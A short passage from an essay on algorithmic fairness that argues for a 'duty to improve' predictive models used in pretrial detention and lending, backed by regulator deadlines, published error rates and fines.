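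A duty to improve is the best choice when mistakes cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, as with jail before trial. A court shouldn't jail a defendant because a random number changed his risk label. The duty also suits the bank in the lending example, because loans there aren't scarce, so an accurate decision about someone in group A takes nothing from anyone in group B. The regulator could set deadlines, publish error rates and fine the bank if it makes no serious effort to improve. If a model remains too inaccurate about one group for decisions as serious as jail, the court should stop using it, even if its error rates are equally high for everyone.
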